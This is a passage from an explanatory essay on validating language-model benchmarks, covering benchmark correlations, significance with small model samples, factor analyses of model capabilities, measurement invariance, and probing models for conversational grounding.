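The same correlations can help check a single benchmark, such as BBQ, which tests for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct option is "Not answerable". A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have failed to detect that the text doesn't contain the answer.

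Desai and colleagues correlated BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks. They averaged the absolute correlations in each group and subtracted the bias average from the reasoning average. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A rising score could mean that the new model reads more carefully, even if its stereotypes haven't changed.

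The comparison doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning alone, because the other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any test would correlate weakly with them as a group. But BBQ's items, like the correlations, suggest that it measures reasoning, and an earlier statistical analysis of other models also grouped it with reasoning.

The check supported the existing label of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with differences between 0.52 and 0.62 on the same scale.

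### Games, question answering and cognitive tests

Checking predictions about situated understanding requires scores from interactive tests. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared games from clembench with two question-answering benchmarks: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and BBH, a set of hard tasks from BIG-bench. The group, which includes Schlangen, also tested the models on particular cognitive abilities.

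In the working-memory test, the model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter three places back. In the emotional-intelligence test, it reads a short dialogue and rates four emotions that a character might feel. In the theory-of-mind test, it judges, for example, whether Mary is likely to know that the crisps in her can are mouldy.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two tests put them in the same order. Without ties,

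τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Eight models make 28 pairs. Working memory and BBH scores put 22 of these pairs in the same order and six in opposite orders, so τ is (22 − 6) / 28, or 0.57.

The table covers eight open models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The values are calculated from the published scores, with a small correction for ties. An asterisk marks correlations significant at the 5% level.

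| Cognitive test | MMLU | BBH | Reference game | Private/Shared | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93* | 0.86* | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.79* | 0.86* | 0.69* | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.71* | 0.64* | 0.62* | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62* | 0.62* | 0.57 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62* | 0.98* | 0.57 |
| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.64* |

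Working memory and emotional intelligence correlate significantly only with games. Momentè and colleagues concluded that causal and logical reasoning correlate with both kinds of test, while social and emotional skills and core executive functions such as working memory correlate more with games. They called the conclusion about social and emotional skills speculative, because nobody has yet designed careful cognitive tests for language models.

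Some of the results fit badly with the claims about what each game measures. Clembench says that Private/Shared, in which a customer has to keep track of what a travel agent knows, tests the agent model. Private/Shared should therefore correlate well with theory of mind, but τ is only 0.33, while Taboo, which clembench links to knowledge of words and the world, reaches 0.64. Private/Shared correlates more strongly with working memory (τ = 0.62). That would make sense if models solve the game by looking back through the transcript, but four of the eight models scored 1% or less on it, so their order means little.

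The cognitive tests don't separate cleanly either. The tests of logical reasoning and pragmatics (understanding things like irony and indirect requests) rank the eight models in exactly the same order (τ = 1), even though the researchers placed the two abilities in different branches of their classification.

Momentè and colleagues also found that games are better than question-answering benchmarks at telling models apart. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 78% and 83% on MMLU, but 90% and 48% on the game Private/Shared. A large gap between models helps rank them, but it isn't evidence of discriminant validity, because it doesn't show which ability caused the gap.

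### What eight models can show

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if unrelated tests would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Eight models can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and only 628 of these disagree with a given order on at most five pairs of models, which corresponds to a τ of 0.64 or more. The probability of a τ that high by chance is therefore 628 / 40,320, or 1.6%. It is 3.1% if equally strong negative correlations count too.

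With six disagreements, τ is 0.57 and the probability is 6.1%, so the lowest significant τ without ties is 0.64. A tie between two models changes the calculation slightly, which is why 0.62 is significant for the reference game and Private/Shared.

This makes the asterisks a poor guide to which correlations differ. Working memory has a τ of 0.62 with the reference game, which is significant, and 0.57 with BBH, which isn't. If two adjacent models in a ranking swap places, τ changes by 2 / 28, or 0.07, which is more than the gap between these correlations. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.86 for a τ of 0.57. The data are compatible with working memory mattering more for games than for BBH, less, or equally.

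A tester who claims a difference has to compare the two correlations directly, for example by recalculating the difference many times with random selections of the models and counting how often it keeps the same sign. The case for emotional intelligence is somewhat better, because it correlates much more strongly with Private/Shared (0.98) than with MMLU (0.36). But its correlation with Taboo is 0.57, so the evidence supports a link with one game more than with games in general.

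The number of comparisons is another problem. Comparing each of the study's 11 cognitive tests with five games and two benchmarks gives 77 correlations. Even if the cognitive tests were unrelated to the games and benchmarks, about two of the 77 would reach 0.64 or −0.64 by chance (77 × 0.031 ≈ 2.4). A strict correction divides the 5% significance level by 77, which raises the threshold to 0.93. Only three correlations reach it: logical reasoning with MMLU, pragmatics with MMLU, and emotional intelligence with Private/Shared. The correlations for working memory are all well below it.

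The correction is strict because it treats the 77 results as separate chances to be wrong, although many of them overlap. Taboo and a version of Wordle with a clue rank the eight models identically, so every result for one is also a result for the other, and a tester shouldn't count their agreement as independent support.

Adding one model can change which results are significant. The published scores include a ninth model, Phi-4-mini, which scored lowest on working memory. With Phi-4-mini included, the correlation between working memory and Taboo rises from 0.57 to 0.61 and becomes significant, because the threshold for nine models is only 0.56. The correlation between emotional intelligence and Taboo falls from 0.57 to 0.44.

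Larger samples help, but only if the models differ enough. *lmgame-Bench*, a benchmark of six video games, reports from results for 13 models that individual games align with core capabilities. At that sample size, τ still has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. With 53 models, the threshold is about 0.19, and the confidence interval around 0.57 shrinks to roughly 0.43 to 0.68. These figures assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. Three of the eight models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5 and probably share much of their training. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families to calculate confidence intervals for their correlations, which usually makes the intervals wider and more accurate.

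Testing more models wouldn't remove a method effect, however. The tests of working memory and emotional intelligence required the models to write out their answers, as the games did. BBH and the tests of logical reasoning and pragmatics were multiple choice, scored by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. Some of the pattern in the table could therefore reflect how well each model produces text in a required form. IFEval, a test of following instructions, had reported correlations of between 0.62 and 0.76 with four of the games, which fits this explanation. But it also correlated with MMLU at 0.64 and with BBH at 0.57, so following instructions may help on tests in general.

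Format can't explain all the correlations in the table, because the theory-of-mind test was multiple choice and still correlated best with Taboo, while the planning test required written answers and correlated best with MMLU. A proper check, following Campbell and Fiske, would give each cognitive test in both formats. If working memory correlated with the games only when models had to write their answers, format would be the better explanation for that correlation.

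### What a low correlation can mean

Two tests of the same construct sometimes correlate weakly because one of them is flawed. The single-word rule in bAbI made some correct answers impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so a low score can mean that a model knows little or that it declined to answer.

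Two tests that don't correlate can also both be good if the construct has several parts. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up scores for five signs, including pulse and breathing. The signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. Safety may be similar, since a model that never leaks personal information can still agree with everything its user says. In a nomological network, each part has its own tests, and the network includes predictions about which parts should correlate.

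Two groups of researchers may also use one name for different things. Desai and colleagues label both Civil Comments and Aegis as safety detection. Civil Comments tests whether a model recognises remarks rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, while Aegis tests whether it recognises unsafe content. An insulting film review could be toxic but harmless, and a polite request for help with a poison is harmful but not toxic. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without either test being faulty.

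Two tests can correlate poorly because one is bad, because the construct has parts, or because the tests define it differently. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, which is an instance of the Duhem-Quine problem, but other evidence can. If a test is bad, its scores will often disagree even with those from a second version built to the same definition. If the construct has parts, tests of the same part should agree with each other more than with tests of other parts. If the definitions differ, people who label the same items under each definition will give different answers, and improving the tests won't make the scores converge.

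This matters for grounding because tests of it differ so much. For example, a weak correlation between Shaikh and colleagues' two counts of acknowledgements would be little evidence about whether acknowledging a partner is a single skill, because the counts use different definitions. A tester would first have to score the same conversations under both definitions, then check whether models that acknowledge well in one setting also do so in another.

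## Separating particular capabilities from general model strength

A newer, larger model usually beats an older, smaller one at arithmetic, history questions and word games. Scores on almost any two tests will therefore correlate across a mixed group of models, which makes it hard to show that either test measures a particular capability. Desai and colleagues found, for example, that reasoning scores correlated as strongly with knowledge scores as with each other.

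The effect can be very large. Suppose that ten older models average 30% on both a reading test and an arithmetic test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the two scores are unrelated among these models. Ten newer models average 70% on both tests, with the same spread and again no relation. In the combined group of 20, the correlation is

20² / (20² + 5²) = 400 / 425 ≈ 0.94,

where 20 is the distance of each group's average from the overall average of 50%. The scores correlate only because developers improved both abilities between the two generations.

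*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives several reasons to expect this among real models. Psychologists draw their test-takers from a natural population, while developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers optimise them for well-known benchmarks.

### A model with two capabilities

The standard tool for finding the abilities behind correlated scores is the latent factor model:

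x = Λf + e.

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, and f is the list of its capabilities, which statisticians call factors. Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each capability. The error e covers everything specific to one test, such as an unusual answer format or luck.

For example, take the blocks and codes tests of conversational grounding from the small network described earlier, the transcripts test of memory for discourse, and another memory test called recall. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, the invented loadings are:

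- blocks = 0.8 × grounding + error
- codes = 0.7 × grounding + error
- transcripts = 0.8 × memory + error
- recall = 0.7 × memory + error

A model that is one standard deviation above average in grounding and half a standard deviation below average in memory should score 0.8 on blocks and −0.4 on transcripts. If it scores 0.5 on blocks, the error is −0.3.

Testers can't observe the capabilities, so they have to infer them from the correlations between scores. Two tests of the same capability should correlate at the product of their loadings. Tests of different capabilities should correlate at that product times ρ, the correlation between the capabilities.

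| Tests compared | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 | One capability behind all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and codes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Transcripts and recall | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Blocks and transcripts | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Codes and recall | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

When ρ is 0.3, the two capabilities are easy to tell apart. When it is 0.9, blocks correlates slightly more with transcripts than with codes, the other grounding test, and the correlations are within about 0.06 of what a single capability would produce. With 50 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, so a tester could easily miss a difference that small.

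The same correlations also fit more than one description. If grounding and memory correlate at 0.9, a tester can rewrite each of them as

capability = √0.9 × general strength + √0.1 × a part of its own.

This version predicts the same scores, so finding a general factor doesn't show that models have a single general ability. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern in people's test scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would explain the pattern. Some psychologists accept the pattern but think it arises because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes.

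### Early factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM. They found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at language modelling (r = −0.50), a difference that a single measure of general strength would hide.

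However, the factor model fitted badly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, produced much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models.

The reasoning factor also depends on very few models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for about 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores. They were the largest instruction-trained models in the study, so the factor may reflect whatever size and instruction training improve together, rather than reasoning in particular.

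Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, assigned 12 tests to four of the broad human abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They took their data from a public leaderboard of 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591.

The planned four-ability model failed because its best solution gave two of the abilities negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest why. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, and a mathematical test both counted as measures of fluid reasoning, but their correlation was only 0.45. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which counted as a measure of reading.

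Ilić and Gignac instead settled on a general factor plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. Part of the difference may come from the length of the tests, which had a median of 300 items and therefore very little random error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63 instead of 0.73, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

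They left open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning skill acquired from training on similar material. The tests were also fairly alike, and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or conversation.

Later studies also found a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer reported 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different tests, models and statistical methods.

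Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened as developers have built models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Scores from four models can vary along at most three independent dimensions, regardless of the number of tests.

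### Scaling laws from public benchmark scores

AI researchers have also tried to predict general strength using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used in training (compute). To fit a scaling law, researchers usually have to train a series of models, which is expensive.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to public test scores from 77 models in 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. This method combines the scores into a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second component that emphasised mathematics and coding and a third that emphasised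 programming brought the total to about 97%.

Within a family, each component S rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν.

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. To predict success on a more complex task, Ruan and colleagues use the components in place of compute:

log-odds of success ≈ a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

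For example, if a is −2, b₁ is 1 and the other components don't matter, a model succeeds 12% of the time at S₁ = 0, 50% at S₁ = 2 and 88% at S₁ = 4.

They accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model has to carry out a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability was especially important for these tasks, although the two components that emphasise it account for less than a fifth of the overall variation. Situated understanding could likewise explain little of the variation across ordinary benchmarks and still matter a great deal in a furniture-assembly job.

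### Putting model size into the factor model

Kearns argues that both approaches leave something out. Latent factor models ignore size, so a factor may just be a stand-in for it. Principal component analysis has no error term, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the estimates of capability. Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and error:

f = w × log n + u

x = Λf + e.

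Here n is a model's number of parameters and w is how much each capability grows with size. The remainder u lets two models of the same size differ in capability. In the main version, Kearns also converts the scores to a log-odds scale that allows for guessing, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

The data came from 4,395 open models and 19 types of multiple-choice puzzle in BBH. In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size.

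The evidence for that conclusion is weak. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion alone removed the dominant factor. Size also explains only part of why the scores rise together. The average correlation between puzzle types fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the estimated effect of size. Models of the same size can differ in overall strength for other reasons, such as better training data.

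The fit measures also conflict on whether the model should include size. The table compares the two versions that use converted scores. RMSEA measures how far the model's predictions are from the observed correlations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) improves as the model makes the observed scores more likely and worsens with each extra parameter.

| Factor model | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) | AIC (lower is better) |
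|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| With size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

The AIC result shows that size helps predict the scores. This is a reason to include size, but the result doesn't show that size is the same thing as general strength.

To compare predictions, Kearns left out one type of puzzle at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a formula to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the omitted type and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the average squared errors on the converted scale.

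| Method | Lower 80% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

Both methods that use other test scores do much better than size alone. The difference between the two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64 for the top 20%). Kearns's model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 types, but a method that was no better would do at least that well about 18% of the time. About 70% of the model's average advantage comes from one type of puzzle, which involves working out when someone could have done something.

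The factors themselves are more promising. One involves counting and simple parsing, and another involves sarcasm and common sense. The third, which appears mainly in the largest models, involves multi-step puzzles, such as tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. This third factor is the closest to keeping a situation model up to date, although the language model only has to read a finished description and choose an answer.

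Kearns's analysis was exploratory, so the factors came from the data and were labelled afterwards. It doesn't show that the capabilities cause the scores, and it covers only one format. It also requires each model's parameter count, which developers of leading closed models generally don't publish, so a tester could not apply it directly to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8, the two models that scored highest in the clembench results.

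### What a single scale can say

If one factor accounts for most of the variation in scores, a single number is a reasonable summary of overall strength. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, for example, merges many benchmarks into one scale. An index like this is useful for tracking progress or for choosing a model when the job isn't yet clear.

It is much less informative about a particular capability. Suppose scores on a grounding game correlate with the index at 0.8. The index then accounts for 64% of the variance in game scores, but among models with the same index, the game scores would still have a standard deviation 0.6 times as large as in the whole group. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were close on MMLU but far apart on Private/Shared.

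Correlation with other general tests doesn't establish what a benchmark measures. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers claim that it measures intelligence because its scores correlate with those of other intelligence benchmarks. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence against the claim. All of them might instead reflect the amount of training compute.

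To find out whether grounding is distinct, a tester can ask how far two grounding tests agree among models of equal general strength. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with an index that includes neither, the partial correlation is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose the blocks, codes and transcripts tests all correlate with the index at 0.8. If blocks and codes correlate at 0.75, their partial correlation, controlling for the index, is (0.75 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.31. If blocks and transcripts correlate at 0.65, their partial correlation is only about 0.03. The raw correlations are similar, but only blocks and codes, the two grounding tests, share much beyond general strength.

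This calculation shouldn't replace the scores themselves. If stronger models really are better at repairing misunderstandings, removing general strength also removes part of the ability the tester wants to measure. Someone choosing a robot to help with furniture cares how well it repairs misunderstandings, whether or not that skill comes from general strength.

### Human theories and tests made for AI

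The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model raises the question of whether testers should expect to find human abilities in language models at all. Freiesleben starts from CHC theory partly because evidence from people strongly supports it, but he calls applying it to such a different kind of system "a non-trivial assumption". He suggests building a richer network by combining theories of human abilities with relations learned from data or extracted from how language models represent words.

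Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: the monitor might show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and interpret test items using the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Models may also differ from one another in ways that people don't, and a human trait such as anxiety may mean nothing when applied to a model.

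The two positions are closer than they seem. Freiesleben borrows a theory from psychology but would still check it against models' scores. Sühr and colleagues accept that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to fit the network established for people. They disagree mainly about where to begin. Freiesleben would start with the human network and revise it if necessary, while Sühr and colleagues would first look for the dimensions along which models differ.

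Human theory seems a reasonable starting point for conversational grounding because the model's partner is often a person, and both have to reach an understanding. It is less certain that grounding relates to other abilities in models as it does in people. People have to remember what their partner said, but a language model can usually refer back to the transcript, so memory may limit its grounding much less. A tester could treat the link between grounding and memory in human theory as a prediction about models and drop it if their scores don't support it.

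### Measurement invariance

Even if people and models both have an ability, the same score may not mean the same thing for both. A test has measurement invariance if people and models with equal ability have the same chances of getting each score:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

Sühr and colleagues explain how to check this with a simple factor model, in which an item's score is α + λ × ability + error. The constant α is the expected score at average ability, and λ is the item's loading.

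Suppose that a typed test of grounding has a loading of 10 for both people and models, but α is 50 for people and 65 for models, perhaps because long descriptions take a model no effort. A person and a model, both of average ability, would be expected to score 50 and 65, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model is better at grounding. If the loading were 10 for people but only 2 for models, the scores would also be a poor guide to which models have more of the ability.

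Testers can't observe ability, so they estimate the intercepts (α) and loadings (λ) in each group and compare them. If only the loadings match (metric invariance), testers can still compare how the ability relates to other variables within each group. Comparing the groups' average scores also requires equal intercepts.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality questionnaire, in which an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things is supposed to measure open-mindedness. The item's loading was 0.60 among 470 people but 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item (0.60²) and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's (0.25²).

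This is a good reason not to interpret GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile. But the study compares differences between people with differences between repeated runs of one model. If one person answered the questionnaire 100 times, the variation might come mostly from mood or carelessness, and the loadings could also be very different from those for a population. The result therefore doesn't show whether the questionnaire would work across many different models, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is debatable.

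Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law but 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's average without making it more capable in general.

Checking for this requires a reasonable number of distinct models in each group. Thousands of models appear on public leaderboards, but many are variants of a few originals, and Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their sample as too similar. With enough distinct models, a tester could match models from two developers by total blocks score and compare their results item by item. If one developer's models fail an item much more often than their matches do, that item probably depends on something besides grounding.

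## Whether a capability inside the model causes the scores

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A researcher could predict vocabulary fairly well from shoe size, but a shoe fitting isn't a vocabulary test, since learning words doesn't make feet grow. A test of grounding could have the same fault. Its scores might match every correlation in the network only because some other property of the models, such as the amount of training, raises all the scores together.

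Borsboom and colleagues base their causal account of validity on this difference. They hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. They therefore want validation researchers to study how the attribute affects scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

Physicists can explain how temperature causes a thermometer's reading. Heat makes the mercury expand, and the glass tube forces it upward. A similar explanation for the blocks test of conversational grounding might be that when an instruction fits two blocks, the model represents both as candidates, which makes it ask which one is meant, and the program awards a point for asking. To confirm this, a tester would have to find where the model represents the candidates, remove one candidate from that representation, and check that the model no longer asks.

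### Why correlations can't meet this standard

A correlation is symmetric and doesn't show what produced it. More tests can rule out a particular alternative explanation to grounding, such as carefulness or general strength, but each new correlation also has several possible causes.

Another limit of factor analysis is that a statistical model of the differences between people doesn't describe a causal process within any one of them, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. If 50 language models all know English equally well, their knowledge of English correlates with nothing, so a factor analysis won't find it, even though every model needs it to read the instructions. Conversely, a factor can summarise why one model outscores another without describing what happened inside either of them when it asked about the red block.

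### Freiesleben's objection and the realist's answers

Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding for language models. Human reasoning plausibly depends on biological and cognitive mechanisms, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. He thinks anyone who claims that the attribute exists must provide particularly strong evidence.

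A realist could look for that evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. If researchers found the parts responsible for reasoning, reasoning would exist as an attribute in Borsboom's sense. Freiesleben replies that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

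Another answer is to accept that if models have no such attribute, nobody can measure it, and people should stop describing benchmarks as tests of capabilities. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people find capability words useful for describing and predicting what models do.

A realist could also identify the capability with the behaviour itself. But behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause behaviour on another, so this version of realism gives up the claim that the capability causes the scores and ends up close to a nomological network account.

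Freiesleben's first reply gives good reason to doubt that anyone has met the causal standard, but not to drop it. The usefulness he appeals to also depends partly on causes. A school could use shoe size to predict children's vocabulary, but the predictions would fail if it gave every child bigger shoes. Developers change their models all the time, often to raise particular scores, and these changes can make predictions based on past correlations fail. A tester who knows what produces the scores is more likely to foresee such failures.

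Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, says that psychologists usually have only "nomological sketchwork", because their theories are too vague to rule out many interpretations. A realist can accept a vague theory for a while, since on that view "intelligence" refers to whatever unobserved thing produces the effects, just as people could refer to heat before they had a theory of it. But someone who gets the meaning of "intelligence" only from the network has nothing else to fix that meaning while the network is vague.

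### Good scores without a link to the world

Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary, can connect each word to other words but to nothing else. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, which usually concern things outside language. A system trained only on text sees members of E. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn M, because nothing in its training data comes from I.

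They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It gets through small talk and can even praise a plan for a coconut catapult. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't help.

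The octopus would pass a conversation test until the bear appears, even though it has no word-world grounding. A model could likewise do well without grounding on any test whose answers it can work out from patterns in text, so those patterns are a rival explanation of a good score.

One reply is that text is connected to the world, since people write "the stove is hot" partly because stoves are hot. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this into an account of reference, in which an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training has given it the function of carrying that information. Training may do this when developers reward a model for factually correct answers. They don't think images or a robot body are necessary or sufficient for reference.

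Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts rather than from what it refers to, and that a model can learn such roles from text. This is plausible for "unless" or "bachelor", but it doesn't help much with "that screw", which refers to a particular object.

A simpler reply is that the argument covers only systems trained solely on text. Many current models also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, so the argument doesn't rule out grounding in them. But this doesn't establish that a given model has any grounding. Models trained on images have still answered questions about pictures without being shown the pictures.

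Observation can settle part of the dispute. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. A current chatbot can suggest sharpening the sticks, and usually adds that backing away would be wiser. The claim was wrong if it meant that no system trained mainly on text could reply usefully to such a message. A defender can say that the training text contained enough similar advice. But if no reply to any message would count as evidence of meaning, the two sides don't disagree about what models can do, and no benchmark result can settle their dispute.

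Looking inside a model can test a narrower claim, that a system trained on symbols learns only which symbols follow which. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They could read the position of the discs from its internal state. When they altered that state to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. So the network had learned something like a situation model and was using it. The experiment bears on whether text can give a model the structure of a situation. It leaves open whether the model refers to anything, since Bender and Koller could accept the result and point out that nothing connected the network to an actual board.

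### Probing for common ground

Researchers usually look for such a state with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. In *Can Visual Dialogue Models Do Scorekeeping?*, Madureira and Schlangen (2022) used probes to look for common ground in models that predate today's chatbots.

The models had learned to hold conversations about a picture that only one of the two partners could see. Both started with a caption, and then one partner asked ten questions and the other answered them. Suppose the answer at turn 3 reveals that it is sunny. Up to that point, only the partner with the picture knows this, so "it is sunny" is private. From turn 3 on, it is shared. Madureira and Schlangen generated such statements and their negations from the questions and answers. The probe received the model's activations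 r after a given turn, together with a numerical code z for the statement, and computed

v = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁[r; z])).

Here W₁ and W₂ are the probe's learned weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and v gives a probability for each label. In the full task, the probe had to predict whether the answerer considered the statement true or false and whether it was private or shared.

A probe might succeed by learning from the statements alone, so Madureira and Schlangen also trained probes with random numbers or zeros in place of the activations. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The two middle columns are for turn 5, and the last two are for 94 examples that people also labelled.

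| Distinction | Real activations | Random numbers or zeros | Probes, small sample | People, same sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 61–62 | 35–38 | 50–52 | 92 |
| True or false | 72–73 | 51–53 | 66–72 | 94 |
| Private or shared | 77–79 | 60–69 | 73–80 | 98 |

The activations clearly contained some of the information, and a probe that used them reached 77% on private or shared. That score is much less impressive than it would look alone, because a probe without the activations could reach 69%. It could do this because some topics tend to come up early in these conversations and others late.

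The labels were also inconsistent from turn to turn. A statement should change from private to shared once and then stay shared, but the probe's labels made this change at the right turn, and only then, for just 38% of statements. For more than half of the statements, the probe's true-or-false label changed during the conversation. Madureira and Schlangen suggest that the training task may be partly responsible, since it gave the partners few reasons to establish mutual understanding.

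Their method also assumes that a fact becomes shared as soon as someone states it. They acknowledge that this isn't always true, and on Clark and Brennan's account the listener first has to give evidence of understanding it. The probe therefore tested something closer to a record of what had been said, which belongs in Schlangen's discourse model. A probe for common ground would need conversations in which a partner mishears an answer, so that a fact is stated but doesn't become shared.

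### What a probe can't establish

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on the model's output, just as a mechanic can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its engine, though the noise doesn't move the car. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

Researchers can go further by changing the model's internal state, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. For common ground, they could take a model whose partner has just told it that there is a dog in the picture, and alter its activations until the probe labels the dog as private again. If the model uses that state, it should go back to saying "a dog" instead of "the dog". If nothing changes, the probe has found a by-product that doesn't affect the model's behavior. If only the articles change, that would suggest a mechanism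 for choosing between "a" and "the". If the model's questions, corrections and references all changed in the expected way, it would come much closer to meeting Borsboom's standard for this one part of grounding.

### Reading more of the model

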